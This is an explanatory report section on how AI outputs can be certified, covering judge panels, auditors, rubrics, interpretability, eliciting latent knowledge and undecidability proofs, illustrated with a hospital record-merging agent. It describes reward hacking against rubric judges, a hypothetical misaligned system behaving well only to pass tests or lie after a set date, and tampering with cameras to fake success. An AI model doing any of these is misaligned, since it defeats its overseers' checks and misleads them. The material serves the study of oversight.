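Yang and colleagues had pairs of AI judges debate each other's verdicts on the tricky comparisons. One weak judge paired with a strong one improved by 24 percentage points to 89.7%. The strong judge had scored 90.0% on its own, so the weak one may have adopted its answers. The researchers are cautious about the gain because their software recorded some unreadable answers as votes for the first option and did not log when this happened, so they could not tell how much of the change came from the debate.

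### Expert panels, boards and auditors

Human committees can do things that a panel of models can't, such as questioning a developer's staff or stopping a release. These committees also differ widely in what they see.

| Body | What it can usually observe | What it can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | The evidence someone submits, such as a proof or a sample of merges | Whether the evidence supports a particular claim |
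| Company board or safety committee | Reports from managers, internal monitors and auditors | Whether to delay a release, demand more evidence or replace managers |
| Outside auditor | The records, systems and staff that the contract opens to it | What opinion to give, but not whether the company may release a product |

An expert panel comes closest to certifying an output, because it can examine the output itself. The five outside experts who accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory in November 2026 had a fixed argument to check. A panel that approved the hospital's script-writing agent after reading 50 scripts would know much less about the next script.

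A board has more power but sees less. News of a faulty script may pass through several people's summaries before it reaches the board. The directors also usually read the same briefing, so they will all miss anything it omits. Kohli's figures for human votes come from people who labelled the items separately, and a board that relies on a shared briefing may well have fewer effective votes.

Outside auditors are about to become much more common at AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Stan, the companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, but the auditors are due by the end of December, so they may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

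Two people in the audit business have criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from being undercut. Both writers have a commercial interest in the subject, but the concern is reasonable. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If all six companies chose from a few firms that used the same checklist, or the same AI model to read the records, their audits could miss the same problems.

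### The case for committees

The best reason to use a committee is that its members can examine different evidence. The hospital could have a model read each script, a program run it on a copy of the database, and a clerk compare some of the resulting merges with the patients' files. A reassuring comment in the script might mislead the model, but it would not affect the program. If the three checks made independent errors, they would have three effective votes, compared with 2.2 for Kohli's nine models. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation between those models to 0.20 would give them 3.5.

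A committee can also include judges with different interests. The company selling the script-writing agent gains from every approval, while the hospital and its patients suffer from a bad merge. If hospital staff can veto a script, the seller cannot approve its own work. The veto is useful even if the staff are no more accurate than the seller's judge, since they have no reason to overlook a problem.

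Disagreement is also useful, because when two judges give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, the hospital knows without any labels that one of them is wrong. In Kohli's MNLI test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items it judged unanimously and 63.1% of the items that divided it. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would have cut the error rate from 28% to about 9%, but 68% of the items would have had to be referred to someone else. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models disagreed more as training changed the generator, so growing disagreement may be a sign to developers that the outputs are unfamiliar to the judges.

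Agreement among the judges is much weaker evidence, because they may share an error. The hospital can find out how often they do by treating the committee's combined verdict as a single judge's and measuring its error rates against trusted labels. This doesn't require the judges to be independent, and it counts their shared mistakes too.

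## Fixed schemes for interpreting outputs and internal states

The judges on a committee may disagree because each has a different idea of a good merge script. The hospital could give them all the same written standard, and outsiders could then see what an approval is supposed to mean. This standard is one kind of *interpretive scheme*, a fixed rule for deciding whether something meets a requirement. Another kind applies to a model's internal activity, where researchers look for signs of what the model has computed, which may differ from its written output. In both cases a person or a model has to interpret the words or signals, and more than one interpretation may be reasonable.

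### How a judge applies a written rule

Written standards vary in detail. A constitution is a list of general principles, such as respecting privacy. A model specification is a longer document that adds rules and examples for particular situations. A rubric is a checklist for a single task, usually with points for each item.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common way to score an output against a rubric. Each item has a weight, which is positive for a wanted feature and negative for an unwanted one. A judge decides which features the output has, and then

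score = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) / (sum of all weights)

ignoring the minus signs. Suppose the hospital gives 1 point for keeping a log, 2 for making a backup, 3 for preserving allergy information and −4 for merging records on name alone. A script that does all four things scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.6. It has most of the points, and the hospital should never run it. A rubric that certifies scripts therefore needs some items that no number of other points can outweigh.

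The judge also has to decide what each item means. Suppose a patient's older record lists a penicillin allergy and a newer one lists "no known allergies". The script keeps the newer entry on the patient's main page and moves the older one to an archive. One careful reader passes the script because it deleted nothing. Another fails it because a doctor writing a prescription will not look in the archive. Lawyers would call the first reader a textualist, who goes by a rule's wording, and the second a purposivist, who goes by its purpose.

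The hospital could add that "preserve" means "keep visible to the prescriber", but readers could then disagree about whether an entry behind a second click is visible. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's general argument that any interpretation can itself be interpreted in different ways, and that following a rule therefore has to rest on training, shared practice and correction by others. Hospital staff manage well enough this way because they know what allergy lists are for and can ask a colleague.

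### How consistently models read the same rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI judges interpret rules the same way. Five open models judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules, adapted from a constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, more than half of the conversations had at least one dissenting judge. For two of those rules, including one that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", more than 85% of the conversations did.

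Individual judges depart from the usual reading less often than these numbers suggest, because one dissenter out of five is enough to break a consensus. If five judges each independently departed from it 13% of the time, they would be split in about half of all cases. For them to be split in 85% of cases, each would have to depart from it about a third of the time, which is still bad.

The judges mostly preferred broad readings, but not for every rule. He and his colleagues then gave the judges instructions for reading the five most disputed rules, based on 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. Judges without instructions disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. Almost any strategy improved agreement on some rules, while only a few strategies helped with others. A hospital that uses AI judges should therefore tell them how to read its rules as well as what the rules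 are.

More detailed documents have similar problems. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They gave the requests to 12 models and looked for the requests on which the models' answers differed most. They also asked three AI judges whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification.

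All five models broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fault in such cases often lies in the specification, because at least one of five very different answers should comply with a clear one. They found direct contradictions, such as risky requests where helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". In other places the specification was too coarse. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused and every refusal complied, although only some suggested safer alternatives.

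In the 9.7% figure, an answer counts as a failure if at least two of the three judges objected. If one objection is enough, the failure rate is 49.4%. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. The pair with the lowest agreement would have agreed on about 51% by chance, given how often each judge objected.

One disagreement closely resembles the allergy dispute. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the response complied because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that omitting two well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attributed most of them to different interpretations, not to carelessness. They deliberately chose difficult requests, so judges would presumably agree more often on everyday ones.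 Their judges also date from 2025, but a contradiction in the document would remain even with a more capable judge.

### Training a model against a rubric

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, report one of the more encouraging results for fixed rubrics. They had language models turn three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions, lightly edited the list, and kept it fixed throughout training. Of these questions, 42 are yes-or-no "gates" and the rest ask for a grade from A to F. The scoring works as follows:

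1. The questions form 40 groups. If a response fails any gate in a group, the group scores −1. Otherwise the group's score is its lowest grade, converted to a number between −1 and 1.
2. Each principle's score is the average of its groups.
3. The total is the harmlessness score or the average of all three principles, whichever is lower.

Suppose a response scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.2 for harmlessness. The average is 0.6, but the total is −0.2. This scoring rule partly solves the problem with the hospital's rubric, because a tidy log could not make up for a dangerous merge in a script.

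Dineen and colleagues used the questions to train a small model whose safety training had been removed. They compared this method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Training method | Unsafe answers, standard tests | Unsafe answers, jailbreak tests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.67% |
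| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |

A separate safety classifier graded the answers for safety, so the improvement does not come only from the model learning to score well with the training judge. The developers can also see which question a response failed, which a single reward score does not show. Both are advantages in training, but the rubric is much weaker as a certificate, because the trained model still gave unsafe answers to about half of the jailbreak prompts, which attackers design to get around a model's safeguards.

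Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that a failure outside the 167 questions may go unnoticed. They suggest that reward hacking is less likely because a model would have to exploit all 167 at once. This is too optimistic, because a model can raise its score by exploiting only a few questions. The same judge also answers every question, so its mistakes are probably correlated.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the effect of longer training. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, using either a weak judge or a strong one. A panel of three stronger models then checked the rubric items for which the judge had newly given credit. With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of this credit early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted half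 of a two-part requirement, gave credit for things the response only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

The panel may also be biased, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias would shift all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it could not make the panel's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

Problems remained even with a better judge. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions when it compared medical answers using the rubrics, but it preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

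The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and the judgements of overall quality also come from models. A rubric for merge scripts would probably have the same imbalance, since asking for a log, a backup and a test suite is easier than foreseeing every kind of false merge.

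*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out random rubric items at each training step, so that a model never trains twice against the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training begins. Either method could reduce the exploitation, but a hospital would still have to find out whether its rubric had missed something important.

### Reading a model's internal states

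A script-writing agent might approve a merge in writing while its internal activity reflected some doubt about whether the two patients were the same person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more worrying reason to look inside a model: a misaligned system may deliberately behave well to pass its tests.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have several ways to interpret them, including three that *alignment and control* (2025) mentions:

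- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. A typical probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a probability, σ(w·h + b).
- A *feature dictionary* breaks the activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The usual tool for this is called a sparse autoencoder.
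- A *translator* is a model that developers train to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. LatentQA is one such method.

The hospital could train a probe on the agent's activations for 1,000 pairs of records, once staff had checked which pairs belonged to the same patient. The probe might then be right on 99% of similar pairs. But if nearly all the pairs from different patients also had different surnames, the probe might have learned to detect different surnames, and it would fail on twins. To find out, the hospital would have to leave a whole category of cases, such as twins, out of training and test the probe on it. The hospital cannot do this for a category that nobody has thought of. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, warns that incorrect or incomplete interpretations can create false confidence in a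 model's safety.

Even an accurate reading of a model's internal state has to be interpreted in context. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* describes a hypothetical warning light that comes on whenever a model is simulating a supervillain. The light would be no cause for concern if the user had asked for a comic script, but it would be alarming if they had asked for help planning a disarmament conference. In the hospital example, a feature for "different people" should be active when the agent rejects a match but not when it merges the records, so a fixed rule based on the feature alone would get one of these cases wrong.

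A more ambitious idea, enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and use the list to argue that the model will stay safe even in unfamiliar conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this exciting but "likely unachievable with current techniques".

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A translator would be especially useful where the agent knows more than the staff. But the hospital can train it only on cases that the staff can check, and this creates a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the agent has correctly worked out from years of test results that two nearly identical files belong to twins, while any clerk would take them for one person. Two different translators could come out of the same training:

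| Pair of records | What the agent has worked out | What a clerk would believe | Translator that reports the agent's knowledge | Translator that predicts the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient who moved house | Same person | Same person | "Same" | "Same" |
| Two patients with the same name | Different people | Different people | "Different" | "Different" |
| Twins with nearly identical files | Different people | Same person | "Different" | "Same" |

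Both translators get a perfect score on any training set, however large, that contains only cases like those in the first two rows. Adding cases where the clerks were wrong and the hospital later found out would help distinguish them, but would not show how the translator behaves on mistakes that nobody discovers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, usually describes this problem in terms of sensors. An AI system predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions that lead to good-looking footage. It might do this by making things go well or by tampering with the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether an efficient procedure can always distinguish such mechanisms by examining the system's internals.

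The post compares this to the Fermat test for whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a. But a few composite numbers always pass, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. People who knew only this test might take "passes the test" to mean "is prime". If they then asked an AI system for a prime with some unusual extra property, it might give them one of these exceptions, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

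If the same were true of camera tampering, neither rewarding honest answers nor studying the model's internals would help, because both would require a distinction that no efficient procedure can make. The comparison is imperfect, since mathematicians have found better tests that do catch numbers like 561. The author knows of no clear example of two mechanisms that cannot be told apart efficiently, but still puts only about a 20% chance on a general theorem that would rule out the problem. An alternative is to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task properly. For the hospital, this would mean checking a merge against evidence that the agent cannot alter, for instance by telephoning the patient.

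### Arvan's argument

In the twins example, the data fit two interpretations. Arvan (2025), a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that this is always so, and that safety testing and interpretability research are therefore attempting the impossible. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers can observe a system in only a finite number of situations.
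2. Any finite set of observations fits indefinitely many interpretations of the system's goal.
3. Some of these interpretations lead to very different behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.
4. Therefore, no test can establish which goal the system has learned.

Arvan compares the goal of telling humans the truth with the goal of telling them the truth until the system gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lying after that. Both goals fit everything anyone could have observed before that date. The date has passed without such an event, but this rules out only one version of the second goal, and a sceptic can choose a later date.

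The argument resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Your past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Your past sums don't show that you meant addition, so they don't show that your answer to 68 + 57 should be 125.

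An agent at a hospital may have learned to merge records that belong to the same patient, or to merge records with the same surname, birth date and address. If the 300 merges that staff checked included no twins, both rules fit the results perfectly. The second rule may well be easier to learn, and an agent that learned it would not be deceiving anyone.

### Objections to Arvan's argument

Many critics would accept that several interpretations fit the data but deny that they are all equally likely. Training does not select a goal at random from all those that fit. A system that tells the truth until a certain date has to track the date and store a second way of behaving, and its training may have rewarded neither. This objection matters most for Arvan's stronger claim that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because there are many more misaligned goals.

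That is a *counting argument*. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the usual form, in which there are many more Xs than Ys, so X is much more likely "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". A system's training may supply such a reason. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a similar argument about AI systems that scheme against their developers. Belrose adds that the counting fails if we reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them.

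This is a good reply to the stronger claim, but the simpler rule is not always the right one. For example, "same surname, birth date and address" is simpler than "same patient". Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end.

Another objection is that the argument applies equally to people, who were the original subject of Kripke's puzzle. A surgeon with a spotless record might intend to behave well only until next March, and patients accept the operation anyway. Arvan largely accepts the comparison and concludes that society should manage AI systems as it manages people, through policing, deterrence and social practices. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because patients know a great deal about how surgeons in general behave, and nobody has comparable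 experience with AI systems that hold power over critical infrastructure.

The argument also rules out only certainty, not estimates of probability. The 1% limit from 300 clean random checks holds whichever rule the agent has learned, as long as future merges come from the same source. It no longer applies if the hospital takes over a fertility clinic and acquires the records of many more twins. The argument is therefore strongest when conditions differ from those of the test, because statistical certificates are least reliable then.

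The conclusion also depends on a claim that Arvan defends separately, which is that language models are so complex that researchers have to interpret them largely by observing their outputs and internal activity. This is not true of an ordinary program. A programmer who reads the code can see whether it contains a check for the date, without waiting for the date to arrive. Modern models are far too complicated to read in this way at present, but that is a practical obstacle and not a logical one. (The logical limits on checking programs in general are a separate matter.)

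A narrower version of Arvan's claim still holds, and it is important for certification. Good behaviour in tests, even with a fixed set of probes, cannot by itself soundly certify a system for situations that differ from the tests.

### Revising the rules as cases arise

Legal systems have ways to handle cases that a statute does not settle in advance. Judges follow earlier rulings, agencies issue detailed regulations, and legislatures amend unclear laws. In a paper, He and colleagues argue that training AI systems on written principles lacks comparable safeguards, and they test a way to rewrite ambiguous rules automatically.

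Researchers had one model read each rule in 12 different ways and measured the disagreement among the readings on a scale from 0 (all 12 agree) to 1 (an even split). A second model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced the disagreement. For a rule that responses must "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after they changed the wording to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". An average of 0.413 is about what would result if one reading differed from the other 11 in every case, and 0.033 is what would result if this happened in about every twelfth case.

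Agreement is easier to reach when a rule requires less. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revised version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly passes the revised rule, but a strict reader could fail it under the original. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions did not see a substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues accept that the method does not guarantee that a new wording matches what the rule's writers intended. All the readings came from one model, so people might still disagree about the new rules.

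The hospital could do something similar by hand. When two judges disagree about the archived allergy, a pharmacist would decide the case, and the hospital would add the decision to its rules as a precedent. Like Zhang and colleagues, it could also generate thousands of artificial cases, find those that divide the judges, and settle them before the agent starts work. But every revision changes what an approval means, so a certificate would have to state which version of the rules it refers to, and scripts that passed an earlier version might need another check.

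### Estimating the failure rate from the mechanism

ARC is working on a way to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically without relying on its observed behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes the aim as calculating this rate from the model's weights and a description of its inputs. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, even if nobody had ever seen it fail. ARC's guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to a model's parts as well as its outputs, so if two neurons are active together on 100 sample inputs, researchers may not assume that they usually are.

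In a toy example, a system receives 100 independent random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fails if their sum exceeds 50. The sum has a standard deviation of 10, so a failure requires a sum more than 5 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Anyone who knows the mechanism can calculate this immediately, whereas a tester who only observed the system would need millions of trials to expect a single failure.

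The calculation depends on the numbers being independent. If all 100 always had the same value, the sum would exceed 50 about 31% of the time. Training creates many such connections between the parts of a model, and an estimate that ignored them could be badly wrong. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) presents this style of reasoning as an alternative to interpretability and formal verification. It produces a reasoned estimate rather than a proof. One assumes at first that quantities are unrelated, then revises the estimate when someone points out a connection.

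ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every type of network has an estimator of this kind that does at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm for one simple type, the multilayer perceptron. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and variances, and computes the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn to estimate the network's average output. This takes less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

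This result is still very far from a certificate for a script-writing agent. A trained model's weights are not random, and the author says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure that training adds and use it in an estimate. In principle, someone could also scramble a model's weights so that nobody could learn anything from them beyond the model's inputs and outputs, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training. Real inputs, such as hospital records, are also much harder to describe mathematically than random numbers.

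The method also needs a mathematical definition of failure. The hospital could write one for a script that deletes an allergy entry, but not for a script that wrongly merges two patients' records, because whether the records belong to the same person is a fact outside the database.

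## Proofs that no general certifier exists, and what they leave possible

No certifier can tell, for every possible script, whether it will ever delete an allergy entry from a hospital's records. This is true even though the failure is precisely defined, and even if the certifier has each script's full code and unlimited time to study it. It follows from theorems more than 70 years old, which several recent papers apply to AI. The theorems are correct, but some conclusions people draw from them go too far.

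### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to work out which will happen, for any program and any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose someone had written a predictor that was always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so a predictor that is always right cannot exist.

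Some programs are still predictable. For example, a program that only prints one word will clearly stop. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show this, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. Computer scientists call a question *undecidable* if no method gives the right answer in finite time for every case.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property that depends on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack, such as never deleting an allergy entry. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. The proof puts an unrelated computation in front of a program, so that whether the combined program has the property depends on whether that computation stops. A method that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting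 problem.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no certifier of whole systems can be sound, complete and tractable, based on two theorems, one about computation and one about evidence.

Rice's theorem makes the certifier's question undecidable for AI architectures that can carry out any computation. Agarwal accepts that this does not strictly apply to today's language models, which have a limited context window and limited numerical precision. The question is decidable but NP-complete for ordinary feedforward networks, which pass data through a fixed series of layers. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists (P ≠ NP).

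The theorem about evidence relies on the fact that a fast certifier can try only a limited number of inputs. In Agarwal's toy example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ. A system with θ = 0.04 is good and one with θ = 0.06 is bad, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A certifier that tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart. To be sound, it must refuse to certify either system, which makes it incomplete because one of them is good.

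Agarwal also calculates how much such a certifier must miss. With n queries, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into at most n + 1 gaps, and at least one gap has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the boundary between good and bad systems lies in the middle of that gap, the certifier has to refuse all the good systems in the lower half. These make up at least

1 / (2(n + 1))

of the possible values of θ. That is 5% for nine queries and 0.05% for 999.

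The bound depends on choosing the boundary after the certifier has chosen its queries. In the example the boundary is 0.05, and a certifier that knows this needs only one query. It enters 0.05 and approves the system if the output is 1, which happens whenever θ is below 0.05. The only good system it refuses is the one with θ exactly equal to 0.05. A certifier that doesn't know the boundary could still beat the bound by choosing each query based on the previous answers. If it halves the remaining range each time, ten queries locate θ to within 1/1,024.

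A more basic problem is the assumption that a fast certifier gets information only from queries. Agarwal's definition gives the certifier the system itself, including θ, so it can compare θ with 0.05 and decide at once, with no errors. The theorem about evidence therefore applies only to testing a system from the outside.

Reading the weights of a real network is much harder than reading one number, but it can cover infinitely many inputs in a single pass, which no number of queries can do. Agarwal's experiment used a network with 32 hidden units that was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. It applied interval bound propagation, which starts with a range of inputs and uses the weights to calculate the range of possible values after each layer. This certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but from 64% upwards the calculated ranges were too wide to show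 whether the network met the requirement. The network may not have met it everywhere, since it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

The trilemma still holds if P ≠ NP, because the theorem about computation is then enough to establish it. However, it is then a worst-case claim that any sound and complete certifier will be slow on some networks. Developers can still use exact solvers on small networks, calculate bounds over a limited range of inputs, or accept a small probability of a false approval.

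*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* also draws a conclusion stronger than its theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The theorem shows that, for any fixed sound verifier, there is a threshold above which it can never prove that a string is both compliant and that complex. The paper concludes that the verifier cannot certify all compliant outputs of high complexity. But the proof only shows that the verifier cannot establish the complexity, and certifying compliance doesn't require that. If the rule were that an output must end in 0, half of all binary strings would comply, including extremely complex ones, and the verifier could certify them by checking the last digit.

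### A gatekeeper that reads the code

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit that does not depend on queries. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones.

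The simplest rule is that a program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. The proof uses a construction from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*:

1. Take any program M and any input to it. Treat the question of whether M stops as a puzzle.
2. Write a plan that amounts to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". It runs M and opens the safe only if M stops.
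3. The plan is safe if M runs forever and unsafe if M stops.
4. Suppose a rulebook had a valid certificate for every safe plan and for no unsafe one.
5. Anyone could then find out whether M stops by running M while also trying every possible certificate for the plan, one after another. Either M would stop or a valid certificate would turn up.
6. This would solve the halting problem, so no such rulebook exists.

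In this proof, unlike in Arvan's argument about interpreting behaviour, the gatekeeper can know exactly what the program's instructions are. The difficulty is working out their consequences. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short plan that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The plan is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. The plan passed every test, up to a million steps. A similar plan based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

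Every sound rulebook also fails to certify some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, because the program would then find it and open the safe. The search never succeeds, so the program is safe but never approved. Adding the program to the rulebook as an exception creates a new rulebook, which misses another program of the same kind. In tests with four simple certifiers, each of these programs was less than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier that missed it.

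### Why "never" is easier to refute than to confirm

If a program opens the safe, a record of its steps up to that moment proves the violation, but a record of a thousand harmless steps does not prove compliance, because the next step may open the safe. A gatekeeper can therefore confirm every violation of a "never" rule by running the program for long enough, but no method can confirm every case of compliance.

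Pérez-Acle also considers confidentiality and eventual response, for which neither side is confirmable in general. The hospital might have requirements of all three kinds:

| Requirement | Can a method confirm every violation? | Can a method confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The script never deletes an allergy entry | Yes | No |
| The script's published report is the same whichever of two diagnoses a patient has | No | No |
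| The script eventually answers every request | No | No |

To check confidentiality, a gatekeeper could run the script once with each diagnosis and compare the reports. If the first lines differ, the leak is obvious. If the reports have matched so far, they may still diverge later, so compliance remains unproved. Some leaks can't be revealed by any finite comparison, because one report may contain a line while the other is empty, and an observer can't tell whether the second run will publish that line later or never.

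A requirement to answer every request has similar problems. A system that answered the first thousand requests may not answer the next one, so finite observation cannot establish compliance. It cannot establish a violation either, because the rule sets no deadline and a request that has gone unanswered for a week may still be answered.

### How often random programs cause trouble

These proofs use programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, and a critic could fairly object that real programs are rarely like that. To measure how often the problem arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but this share fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no violations.

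For confidentiality, a small share of compliant programs (up to 0.37%, depending on length) kept failing however long the test ran. In all the cases Pérez-Acle analysed, the two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

The simulation suggests that hard cases are rare among random programs, but a hospital should not adopt 128 steps as a safe limit. The error counts leave out programs that the analysis could not classify, and the random programs could load only the numbers 0 to 7, which makes long delays unlikely. A programmer can easily write a longer delay on purpose. In Pérez-Acle's machine, a program that counts down from 63 before opening the safe opens it at step 129. Training an agent to pass a 128-step test could favour such programs.

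### Finite machines and time limits

Real computers have limited memory, and hospitals limit how long scripts can run. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network always finishes after a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, a certifier can in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output. This makes the question decidable, but checking every input is impractical unless the input is very small. An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of plain text, has roughly 10^90 possible values.

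A time limit also makes the gatekeeper's question decidable. If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for T steps and see whether it tries to open the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper's method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. If the method finishes well before the limit, the program still has time to act, and the prediction is wrong. A method that is always right must therefore take about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor.

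Pérez-Acle wrote a program of this kind against each of eight checkers. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full time limit was right. The other seven, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong at every time limit.

If memory is the only limit on a program, checking it can take impractically long. A program with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 states, and a checker that handled a billion steps per second could need about 40 trillion years. Pointing out that real machines are finite therefore correctly answers the claim of undecidability, but often doesn't help in practice.

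The result applies to learned judges because a reward model can score a script in much less time than the script may take to run. It must therefore be wrong or abstain on some scripts. But the theorem concerns only the worst case and does not limit a checker's average speed. A fast checker that refuses any script it cannot analyse can still be sound.

### Systems chosen because they are easy to check

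The theorems rule out a method that works for arbitrary programs, but a designer does not have to start with one. *design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the argument from Rice's theorem "proves too much", because it applies equally to the property "adds 2 numbers". No method can determine for every program whether it adds two numbers, but a programmer can easily write a program that does and prove that it works.

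Melo and colleagues propose that designers build AI systems from components they have proved to meet the requirement, and combine them only by operations that ensure the result meets it too. Designers could build an unlimited number of systems this way without having to analyse arbitrary ones.

For models that always halt, Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter. A judge function checks each output, and the system replaces any output that fails with a default that passes, so every output it returns has passed the check. This guarantee is sound if the judge is correct. Melo and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that defining such a judge is the main practical difficulty. The guarantee can also fail when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the agent may never halt and there may be no final output to check. A fixed limit on the number of steps would ensure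 that the agent halts.

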